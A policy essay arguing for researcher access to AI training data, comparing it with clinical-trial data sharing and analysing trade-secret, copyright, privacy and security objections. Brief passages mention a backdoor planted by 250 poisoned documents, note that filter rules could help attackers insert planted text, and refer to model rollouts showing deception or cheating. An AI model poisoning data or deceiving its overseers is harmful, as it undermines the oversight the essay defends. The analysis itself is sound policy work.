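The strongest legal duties cover the least detailed information. A 2007 US law requires most drug trials beyond the earliest phase to be listed on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Summary results, which are tables of averages and side-effect counts, are generally due within a year of completing the main measurements. The EU has similar rules. Registration makes it harder for a company to hide a trial whose results it dislikes.

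Many sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, fail to meet even these duties. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that about 41% of the trials covered by the US deadline had met it, although the law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. In the EU, Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that about half of the trials due to report results had done so. Companies had reported results for 68% of their due trials, compared with 11% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

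Drug companies write a detailed clinical study report for each trial and send it to regulators when they apply for a licence. The report includes the protocol (the plan written before the trial), the analysis plan and the full results tables, and runs to hundreds or thousands of pages (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012, *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*). Since November 2010, anyone has been able to request these reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU.

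The EMA also publishes reports without waiting for a request, under its Policy 0070. It published the first in October 2016, stopped in December 2018 because of Brexit, made an exception for COVID-19 medicines in 2020 and restarted in September 2023 (Fernández López, 2024, *Legacy procedures*). The policy expanded in April 2025 and now covers major changes to existing licences as well as new drugs (Kirkegaard, 2025). The EMA published 5,370 documents totalling 2.4 million pages in 2025, according to its *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026).

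Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to share patient-level data, the individual measurements for each person in a trial. Policy 0070 includes plans to publish this data, but the EMA had set no date for doing so by 2022. Researchers usually have to apply for it through platforms such as Vivli, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project and ClinicalStudyDataRequest, which companies join voluntarily.

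### Applying for patient-level data

ClinicalStudyDataRequest has a fairly typical procedure. The researcher submits a proposal with a study protocol, a timeline, funding sources, conflicts of interest and publication plans. The form takes 30 to 60 minutes to complete, according to *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*. An independent panel reviews the proposal's scientific merit. If the panel approves, the researcher's institution signs a data-use agreement. The researcher then analyses the data in a locked remote environment and can take away results but not patients' records. The last step is to publish the findings.

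*Sharing individual participant data* describes much the same sequence for platforms in general, though some let researchers download the data. An independent panel doesn't always make the final decision. On both ClinicalStudyDataRequest and Vivli, the company that produced the data may refuse a request, according to *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency’s “Consultation on proposals for legislative changes for clinical trials”*, a response to a UK consultation on trial law. It adds that ClinicalStudyDataRequest has had fewer requests than expected and that researchers given permission to use the data don't always do so.

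Vivli lists 8,711 studies. By 1 October 2026 it had received 2,233 requests, of which 1,054 had succeeded and 281 had not (Vivli, 2026). Researchers had withdrawn 865, though these categories overlap. The shared data had led to 646 publications. Vivli doesn't explain why researchers withdrew so many requests, or how long the other researchers waited.

Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, asked the sponsors of 62 trials for enough data to repeat the main analysis. They chose the trials at random from those that had supported recent EU drug approvals. They received data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days. Part of that wait was due to delays at the researchers' own legal department.

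Of the 52 trials whose data the team couldn't get, 40 belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy. The most common reason was that an extension of the trial was still running, followed by confidentiality. Pfizer refused one request for lack of scientific merit, although a journal had already reviewed and accepted the research plan. In two diabetes trials whose data was approved for sharing, the company had deleted patients' body weights to protect their anonymity, so the team couldn't check the weight-loss results.

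All ten reanalyses supported the original conclusions. This is reassuring about those trials, but companies may be more willing to share data when they expect the results to hold up. Few researchers use the platforms to check results. Most want to study something new, and only three of the 88 published outputs that Siebert and colleagues identified from the three platforms were reanalyses of a trial.

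### The Tamiflu reports

Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic. The United States had bought nearly $1.5 billion worth before the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Several health agencies believed that Tamiflu reduced complications or hospital admissions, largely because of a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials by the drug's manufacturer, Roche. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show that the drug reduced complications.

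In 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the data. That December, Roche publicly promised to release full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". Over the next year and a half, it supplied only part of the reports, about 3,200 pages.

Doshi and colleagues, who were among the reviewers, list Roche's changing explanations. Roche told the reviewers that another group was starting a similar analysis, that the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, that they already had all the detail they needed, and that assessing drugs was the regulators' role. It also questioned their independence. The agreement would have required them to keep the data and the agreement's existence secret, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a review.

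The reviewers then asked the EMA for the reports in January 2011. Four months later they had 16 of them, totalling 25,453 pages with no redactions (Doshi and Jefferson, 2016, *Open data 5 years on*). But the EMA had never received full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it hadn't asked for them.

Roche eventually provided more, and the reviewers obtained reports for 83 trials. Their review, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), found that Tamiflu relieved adults' symptoms about 17 hours sooner but made no difference to hospital admissions. It also caused nausea and vomiting. The drug seemed to reduce pneumonia when doctors reported unconfirmed cases, but in the five trials that required a more detailed diagnostic form, the apparent benefit could have been due to chance.

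These conclusions are still disputed. Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* included the criticism that the review's methods were "often unclear and inappropriate". In 2015, Dobson and colleagues analysed patient-level data from Roche's trials and reached more favourable conclusions, finding fewer hospital admissions among people who really had influenza. A foundation that had received money from Roche paid for that study. Access to the records showed that governments had been relying on a much weaker case than they thought, but it did not settle the question.

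Later requests to the EMA went less smoothly. Doshi and Jefferson made 12 between 2011 and 2015 and received data for 11. The nine that were complete by June 2015 took a median of 43 weeks, and the slowest took more than three and a half years. One set of reports arrived in 22 batches averaging 289 pages, which the researchers had to piece together.

### Study 329

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran a trial known as Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on 275 adolescents with major depression. Each patient took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 paper on the trial concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents with major depression.

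*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial under an initiative that asks companies to correct misleading papers and lets independent groups do so if the companies won't. GSK had already put its study report online. It gave the researchers patient-level data through a remote portal and, after negotiation, the case report forms, on which clinicians had recorded what happened to each patient.

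These forms ran to about 77,000 pages, and the team could read them only on the portal, which was so slow to use that in practice one person did the work. The team checked the forms of the 85 patients listed as having withdrawn from the trial and of eight more known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they reviewed.

The reanalysis found no convincing benefit. Average depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance and was well below the four points that the protocol treated as meaningful. The only significant benefits in the 2001 paper were on four measures that were not in the protocol. The company wrote in its study report that these measures were part of an analysis plan written before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. The team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan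 but never received it.

The table shows how many patients each analysis counted as having suicidal or self-injurious behaviour.

| Analysis | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 2 |

Part of the difference is because the reanalysis also counted events while patients were coming off the drug. Labelling contributed too, because the company had recorded most suicidal events as "emotional lability", a term that could cover ordinary mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that others might classify a few cases differently, and they disclose that two members of the team had done paid or expert work for people suing drug companies. They published their data and coding so that others could check their decisions.

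Most of the change in the conclusions came from the protocol and the study report rather than from the most detailed records, the patient forms. In the forms it read for paroxetine patients, the team found 159 adverse events, compared with 136 in the company's listings for the same patients. That is a substantial omission, but the team would have found that the drug didn't work even without the forms.

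The correction has had limited effect on the published record. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that other papers have cited the 2001 paper 451 times, some of them favourably. The journal attached a warning to the paper only in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued for its retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had no standing, and that the journal's own review was still open in April. US authorities, who had their own legal powers, acted much sooner. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents.

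### Confidentiality in court

Drug companies have argued that study reports are confidential as a whole. The main test of this argument was *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA*. In 2015, the EMA removed some passages from a study report on PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and decided to release the rest to another drug company. PTC sued, arguing that the law should presume the entire report to be confidential.

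The EU Court of Justice rejected this in January 2020, against the advice of its Advocate General. The EMA could examine the report passage by passage, and PTC had to explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm its commercial interests. A general fear that rivals might misuse the information was not enough. The judgment preserved commercial confidentiality but required the company to show what needed protecting.

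The EMA now refuses few requests outright. Of the 475 requests it closed in 2025, it granted full or partial access in 309 and refused 14, ten of them to protect commercial interests. Most of the rest were withdrawn or were for documents it didn't hold. Delay is a bigger problem, with another 421 requests waiting in a queue. Drug companies made 336 of the 732 new requests that year, while universities and research institutes made 137. Rivals evidently find the documents useful, so companies have some reason to worry about competition.

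In 2016, Doshi and Jefferson wrote that the FDA, by contrast, treated study reports as confidential commercial information, with few exceptions. A researcher's chances of seeing a given report could therefore depend on which regulator they asked.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A trial is much easier to share than a training corpus. It has a fixed list of patients and a protocol that defines what the researchers meant to measure. The researchers who reanalyzed Study 329 could therefore show that the company had departed from its own plan. A researcher who found dangerous biology in a training corpus would have no plan to compare it with unless the developer had written down before training what its filters were supposed to remove.

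When Roche stalled, the Cochrane reviewers could also turn to the EMA, which already had many of the reports because drug companies must give regulators detailed evidence before they can sell a drug. AI developers in the EU and the United States don't need a comparable licence, and no public authority routinely holds their corpora. Researchers could use EU law on public access to documents to request any technical file the AI Office had obtained, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect such files. The PTC judgment can't help researchers get a corpus that only the developer has.

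Trial patients sign consent forms and know researchers will study their records, even if they don't expect outsiders to do so 20 years later. Most people whose posts or conversations end up in a training corpus never agreed to take part in research. Their personal details are also scattered through ordinary text, which makes them harder to remove than a column of names.

Drug companies also usually hold patents, and EU law prevents makers of generic drugs from relying on the original company's trial data for several years after approval, even if the study reports are public. An AI developer whose data recipe leaked would have no equivalent period of protection. The EMA's experience therefore doesn't show that publishing training data would be commercially harmless.

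### What it still supports

The record of clinical-trial data sharing supports the case against relying on promises. Roche made a specific public commitment and took years to fulfil it, and most of the companies that refused Siebert and colleagues' requests had sharing policies. A law would be a safer basis for access to AI training data than a pledge, though AI developers may behave better than these companies did.

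Study 329 also shows why researchers sometimes need to read the records themselves. Suppose a developer sorts its rollouts by type of failure and files most cases of deception under "formatting error". If a researcher asks how many rollouts involved deception, the developer could report a low number that matches its database. The trial's "emotional lability" label had much the same effect. If developers run the queries, researchers would need the labeling rules and a random sample of the underlying records to check the labels.

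Safety researchers might not need everything, however. In Study 329, the trial plan and the full report mattered more than the 77,000 pages of case report forms. For training data, the equivalents might be the filtering rules, the reward design and the log of changes during training. A law could start with access to those and allow deeper inspection when researchers had a specific question after reading them.

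Few researchers would probably use the right to check developers' claims. Reanalysis is slow and does little for a researcher's career, and Le Noury and colleagues had no grant for theirs. If a mandate depends on volunteers, most claims could go unchecked, so the mandate might need to include funding for some reanalyses.

Registration is the easiest idea to borrow from clinical trials. The Cochrane reviewers at first didn't know how many Tamiflu trials existed, so they couldn't tell what was missing. A register of major training runs and the datasets used in each would give safety researchers a list without revealing the data itself. The low reporting rates for trials suggest that somebody would also have to check the register and fine developers who left out runs or datasets.

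## Do trade secrets and copyright exposure rule out a mandate?

A training recipe has little protection besides secrecy, so a leak could hurt an AI developer more than it would hurt a drug company. Developers also have reason to refuse access because the corpus may contain evidence for people who want to sue them. These are good reasons not to publish a corpus, but much weaker reasons not to let a few people study it in confidence.

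### What a rival could learn

The most detailed public version of the developers' case is probably xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its suit against AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. xAI argues that a company's model stands out largely because of data its rivals lack. In its example, any developer would think to collect legal text from the courts' own websites, but one that also used the legal site Justia, or assembled a private collection of briefs, might end up with a better legal model. A rival that learned of those sources could obtain them too. xAI also says that disclosing the size of its datasets would help rivals find gaps in their own, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would show them which data works best.

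Much of this is plausible. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models to find a good mix of topics, and a rival who had the final mix could skip that work. The rival couldn't easily work out the mix from the finished model. Membership inference does poorly on pretraining data, which frustrates safety researchers but keeps a developer's recipe fairly safe unless somebody leaks it.

A researcher with access to the data could later join a rival. xAI has accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to get trade secrets. A judge dismissed the suit, and xAI has appealed, according to MLex (2026). Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* explains that the court would not infer that OpenAI had benefited just because former xAI staff had allegedly taken confidential material and then done similar work there. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* adds that proving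 such a case might require deep access to the rival's training data, weights and development history. Developers can't count on a lawsuit to remedy a leak, so they have good reason to want strict conditions before researchers get access.

Courts already set such conditions for expert witnesses. For highly sensitive material, the federal court for northern California publishes a model order that excludes experts who have worked for a competitor or expect to. The same rule for AI safety researchers would exclude many of the best-qualified people, because many of them have worked at a large AI company. A ban on joining a rival for a year or so after an inspection might be enough, since training methods become outdated quickly.

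### Sharing a secret without losing it

US federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't generally know it. California's test is much the same. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also requires commercial value and reasonable steps, and adds that the information must not be generally known or easily available to people who normally deal with that kind of information.

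None of these definitions requires the owner to be the only one who knows the secret. xAI makes its employees sign confidentiality terms, gives them access only to the datasets they need, and ends that access when a project no longer requires it. It cites these controls as proof that the information is secret. If an engineer can use a dataset on those terms without it losing its trade secret status, a vetted researcher could too. One more person could leak the data, but it would still be legally protected.

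The EU directive leaves room for a mandate. It does not override laws that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities, and it protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A mandate would still have to be proportionate, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business.

Developers would find it easier to show that an inspection exposes trade secrets than that a public summary does. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific details, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions. A reward signal is about as specific as a recipe, so supporters of a mandate should assume that researchers will see trade secrets and focus on how to protect them.

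### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a short disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no secrets. In January it asked the court to block the law while the case continued.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. xAI's main claim was that forcing a company to publish a trade secret destroys the secret and is therefore a "per se" taking, the kind that usually involves seizing or occupying property. Hattingh knew of nobody who had won a per se claim over trade secrets. xAI's fallback claim was a "regulatory" taking, in which a rule harms property so badly that it amounts to a seizure. To decide whether one has occurred, courts weigh the economic damage, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested,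 and the character of the government's action.

xAI also argued that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset", and xAI said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013). He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI had also acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. The judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published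 their summaries without apparent difficulty (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026), which probably also weakened xAI's case.

The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test instead of strict scrutiny, the toughest test, which requires a state to have a compelling reason for a law and to fit the law tightly to that reason. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that was not enough to block the law. He was not persuaded that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

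xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It argued in its opening brief that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had offered and was not a sufficient one (MLex (2026) summarises the brief). California replied that the summaries are factual product information, and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The lower court has paused its own proceedings, and AB 2013 remains in force.

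Supporters of AB 2013 compare the summaries it requires to food labels. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) stresses that the law doesn't require anyone to hand over a dataset. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief for the state, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products. Swift's *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (2026) reports that xAI compares its secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola. The label comparison is a fair defence of AB 2013, but it would do little to justify a right of inspection, which would let researchers see the data itself.

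Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could also undermine the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A law on confidential access might still survive, because several of xAI's arguments depend on the information being made public. The company objects that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential, and that competitors can use the details while ordinary consumers can't. A law on researcher access could let companies mark material as confidential, limit access to people with the skills to use it, and exclude competitors. It could also be justified by public safety, a stronger interest than consumer curiosity.

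The free-speech claim would be weaker too. Bernal distinguished between making a company tell the public something, which called for strict scrutiny unless the speech was commercial, and making it report to the government. Letting an inspector read existing records involves even less speech than a report, although writing new documentation for the inspector would involve some.

One precedent xAI relies on is a bigger problem for inspection than for publication. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organisers to their land, because owners have a right to keep people out. A developer could make the same argument about researchers in its offices. The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a permit or similar benefit, but US developers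 don't need a permit to release a model. Remote access, or having a regulator collect the data, would avoid a physical visit, but developers might then argue that they also have a right to keep people out of their data.

### Pesticides, cigarettes and drug prices

The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency its health and safety data. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of that data and, after a period of exclusive use, draw on it when judging competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that the data was property, but its answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted it:

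- Before late 1972, the law had made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected it. There was no taking.
- From then until 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After the 1978 changes, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. There was no taking.

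A mandate that applied only to future training runs would therefore be legally safer than one that also covered existing models. AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen xAI's claim. But giving developers advance notice may not be enough to protect a mandate. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, the Court said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can offer in exchange for the seller's property. Developers would argue that the same is true of selling a chatbot.

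Monsanto could not block the disclosures in advance, because it could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. A federal mandate might therefore stand even if it took trade secrets, with taxpayers covering the loss. The Court also said that owners lose a trade secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Disclosure to researchers who had accepted that duty would not destroy the secret.

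*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the best precedent for developers. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck this down as a taking. xAI quotes the court's view that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable trade secrets.

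Safety alone may not justify publishing a recipe. But federal law already required tobacco companies to give the health department a combined list of ingredients, which officials had to keep confidential. For research on training data, the case is mainly a warning about what researchers publish. A report that 40 documents about a toxin had got through a filter would not resemble the Massachusetts lists, but one that listed every source in a corpus, with its share of the mix, would look a lot like them.

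A more recent case gives mandates more support. Oregon makes drug companies report information about prices and costs, and may publish their trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. At the time of the case, it had never published any, according to inversecondemnation, a blog on property law. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit overturned a ruling in the industry's favour. Part of the Appeal's *What you don’t know can hurt you* explains that the industry's property claim failed because it challenged the law as a whole, and the court could not conclude that every possible publication would be a taking.

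Oregon collects information in confidence and decides case by case what to publish, which is close to what a law on researcher access would need. The legality of this system may not be settled, however. In a petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade group, asked whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lose their protected expectations of secrecy.

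### The other reason for secrecy

Authors who sued Anthropic established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The legal maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 a work, which would have come to $75 billion for those books.

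Training data can also create legal risks beyond copyright. A proposed class action accuses xAI of training Grok on sexual images of children, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The allegation is unproven, but an outsider's search of the data could help confirm or refute such a claim.

Safety research could easily turn up evidence for such suits. A researcher checking for memorized text or contaminated benchmarks would probably notice a large collection of pirated novels. A wish to hide lawbreaking is a poor reason to refuse access, but the law on training is unsettled, and a developer that honestly believes it acted legally could still face years of expensive litigation. Companies that expect hostile readers also have a reason to keep fewer records, which would leave researchers with less to inspect.

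### How plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's data

xAI cites a September 2024 order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by book authors, as evidence that courts treat training data as a trade secret. The same case shows that a developer can let its legal opponents look at the data anyway. OpenAI made the data available at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other networks. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and sign a confidentiality agreement. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. OpenAI could provide a computer for notes, which the lawyers could copy to another device at the end of the day while an OpenAI representative watched.

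The New York Times and other newspapers searched training data in a separate suit, using two virtual machines that OpenAI set up. In November 2024 they told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers had to redo a good deal of work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested. The newspapers also argued that OpenAI was best placed to search its own data because it had the tools.

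Confidential inspection of a frontier developer's training data is therefore feasible, at least when well-funded lawyers inspect pretraining data. Safety researchers might find the Tremblay arrangements too restrictive. A lawyer can search for known books on an isolated computer, but data attribution needs the model's weights and a lot of computing power, and many other studies need custom software. In both cases, a judge could also settle disputes. Researchers would need an authority with similar powers, or a developer could slow their work with little consequence.

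The lawsuits are less helpful as a guide to what researchers could publish. Lawyers inspect data to win a case, and much of what they learn can stay under seal. Safety researchers need to tell others what they found, so they can't just adopt a court's confidentiality order. Oregon's approach of deciding on each disclosure separately suits them better.

### Subpoenas and a safe harbour

A confidentiality agreement between a researcher and a developer does not stop a court from ordering the researcher to testify or hand over notes. US federal law has no general privilege for researchers, and courts have ruled differently in past disputes, so developers can't be sure how a judge would rule. In 1998 an appeals court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their interviews with staff at its rival Netscape. In 2012 the same court let prosecutors obtain some of Boston College's confidential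 interviews with former Irish paramilitaries.

The notes might matter less than developers fear, because a plaintiff who has already sued can ask the court for the data itself. A published finding is more dangerous, because plaintiffs have to make a plausible case before they see any data, and a report that a corpus contained pirated books would help thousands of authors do so.

A safe harbour for developers could reduce this risk, but much would depend on its terms. The worst version would give a developer immunity for whatever a researcher found. A company with a pirated library could then gain immunity by inviting a researcher to inspect it. Authors would lose their claims, and the company's rivals would see that piracy is profitable.

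US aviation law has a narrower protection, which bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue, and lawyers can use the factual records that the board's investigators gather. A law on training data could similarly keep researchers' reports and notes out of copyright suits while leaving authors free to seek the same facts from the developer. The law should not protect anyone who trained on child abuse images or hid records from an inspector.

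Even this version has drawbacks. If researchers also had to keep quiet about pirated books, some authors would never learn that they had a claim. But letting researchers publish what they found would show plaintiffs what to look for, so the protection would do little for developers. The better compromise is probably to let researchers publish while keeping their work out of evidence. It is unclear whether that would make developers more cooperative.

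### Is itemised disclosure impossible?

California's AB 412 would make developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has opposed it from the start. Mullin (2025) welcomed the bill's delay as a relief for small developers in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*. The bill returned a year later, and Mullin (2026) argued in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* that it demands information that often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain.

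A strong objection to AB 412 is that even a developer with unlimited money could not find out who owns each of the billions of web pages it collects. In the United States, copyright covers a blog post or a snapshot as soon as somebody creates it, even if the owner never registers it, so no complete list of works and owners exists to check a corpus against.

A researcher can search for toxin recipes, or read rollouts for signs of cheating, without knowing who owns the copyright in any of the text. The developer only has to provide the data it holds, not describe every item in it.

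The EFF's point would apply to an access law that demanded records the developer never made, such as the reason for each filtering decision on a model released years ago. A legislature could avoid this problem by telling developers which records to keep for future training runs. That would also fit the reasoning in *Monsanto*, since developers would know the terms before they invested. The burden on small developers would matter less if the law covered only frontier companies, which already store far more data than any researcher is likely to ask for.

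## Can the corpus be inspected without exposing people or helping attackers?

Confidentiality terms can protect a developer's trade secrets from researchers. They give less protection to people whose home addresses, medical histories or private messages are in the corpus, because those people were never asked to agree to them. A corpus could also be useful to thieves and attackers. Supporters of access reply that researchers could study the data without seeing most of it, on hardware that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the answer. Google and several partners used such hardware to test a model in August 2026, but nobody is known to have used it to search a frontier corpus.

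### People who never agreed

The people described in a web corpus often didn't post that information about themselves. Users' conversations with a chatbot are more sensitive, because people tell it things about their health or marriage that they would never publish.

Giving independent researchers access to a corpus can expose people, even though its web pages were public and the developer's own staff can look at the rest. The corpus may still contain pages that their authors have since deleted. Personal details scattered over billions of documents are also hard to put together by hand, but someone with an index that finds any phrase within seconds could collect everything the corpus contains about one person. Such an index also makes safety research practical.

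The risk depends a lot on the data. Preference data built from users' conversations could reveal a great deal about real people. Rollouts from mathematics and coding tasks probably reveal little, which strengthens the case for giving researchers access to these rollouts, since they have no good substitute.

### A legal basis in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything anyone does with personal data, including reading it. A developer would therefore need a legal basis for giving a researcher access to the data, and the researcher would need one for reading it. Consent is one of six possible bases, but nobody could collect it from everyone mentioned in billions of web pages.

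A developer under a mandate could probably rely on another legal basis, its legal obligation to process the data. The closest recent guidance is the EDPB's September 2026 guidelines on the Digital Services Act. In them, the EDPB accepts that a platform's duty to protect children under the Act can be a legal basis for processing personal data, if the platform demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. The EDPB also tells platforms to avoid age checks that clearly identify users, and not to rely on that duty alone to store people's ages permanently. By analogy, a law on training data could give a developer a basis for letting researchers search users' conversations, but not for handing over the full logs when a search would be enough.

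This is only an analogy. The guidelines deal with platforms, and their chapters cover subjects such as illegal content, advertising, recommender systems and the protection of minors. None is devoted to researchers' access under Article 40 of the Act. (The "Article 40" in their table of contents is a different one, the GDPR's article on codes of conduct.)

Researchers would also need their own legal basis for using personal data, since a mandate would oblige only the developer. A public university might be able to rely on doing research in the public interest, if the law gives it that task. Others would probably have to claim a "legitimate interest", which means showing that they need the data and that people's rights don't outweigh the research.

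The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, politics and sexuality. A web corpus is full of such data, and no filter can separate it out cleanly. The regulation has an exception for scientific research, but that exception requires a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards. A mandate could provide that basis, while a voluntary agreement between a company and a researcher can't. This is a fairly strong argument for legislation, even if developers cooperate.

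The GDPR does relax some rules for research. It treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected, provided there are safeguards, and researchers need not notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort. But they must use no more personal data than the project needs, which favours searches and statistics over copies of the data.

### What an attacker could gain

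The most detailed public account of the security risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of attack or accident. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without the access, "medium" means the access helps in a meaningful way, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table compares the ratings for training data with those for read-only access to a model's internals, including its weights.

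| Risk | Training data | Model internals, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Not rated | High |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation, including poisoning | Medium | Not rated |
| Jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards | Low | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
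| Access that continues after it should have ended | Not rated | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data about as risky as access to the weights, and permission to change a model as riskier than either. They call all the ratings "merely indicative".

The matrix puts all training data in one row, even though some kinds reveal far more than others about how the model was built. Capability reconstruction gets its high rating because methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques amount to a blueprint for the model. A reward signal might reveal a lot of that blueprint, but searching web text for toxin recipes would reveal very little.

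There is good precedent for the high rating for accidental exposure. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another of the paper's examples, a contractor left open a folder that listed websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, though there is no sign that anyone misused it. Because Meta had let the files leave its own machines, the LLaMA leak is a strong argument against giving researchers copies, but a much weaker one against letting them run searches.

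On poisoning, the paper cites the experiments in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. But the experimenters mixed those documents into the data at random, so the attack didn't depend on knowing what else the corpus contained. An attacker would probably learn more from the filter's rules and the crawler's schedule, which could show how to get planted text into the corpus. A researcher's published report could reveal the same thing by describing what a filter misses.

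Hazardous knowledge is a problem mainly in the data that a developer discards. A good biosecurity filter gathers the most dangerous documents it finds into one set, and anyone checking the filter would want to test that set. Much of it came from the public web, so stealing it would mostly save a thief time, but that could matter for someone who didn't know what to look for. The developer could keep the documents encrypted and use classifiers to examine them instead of having people read them.

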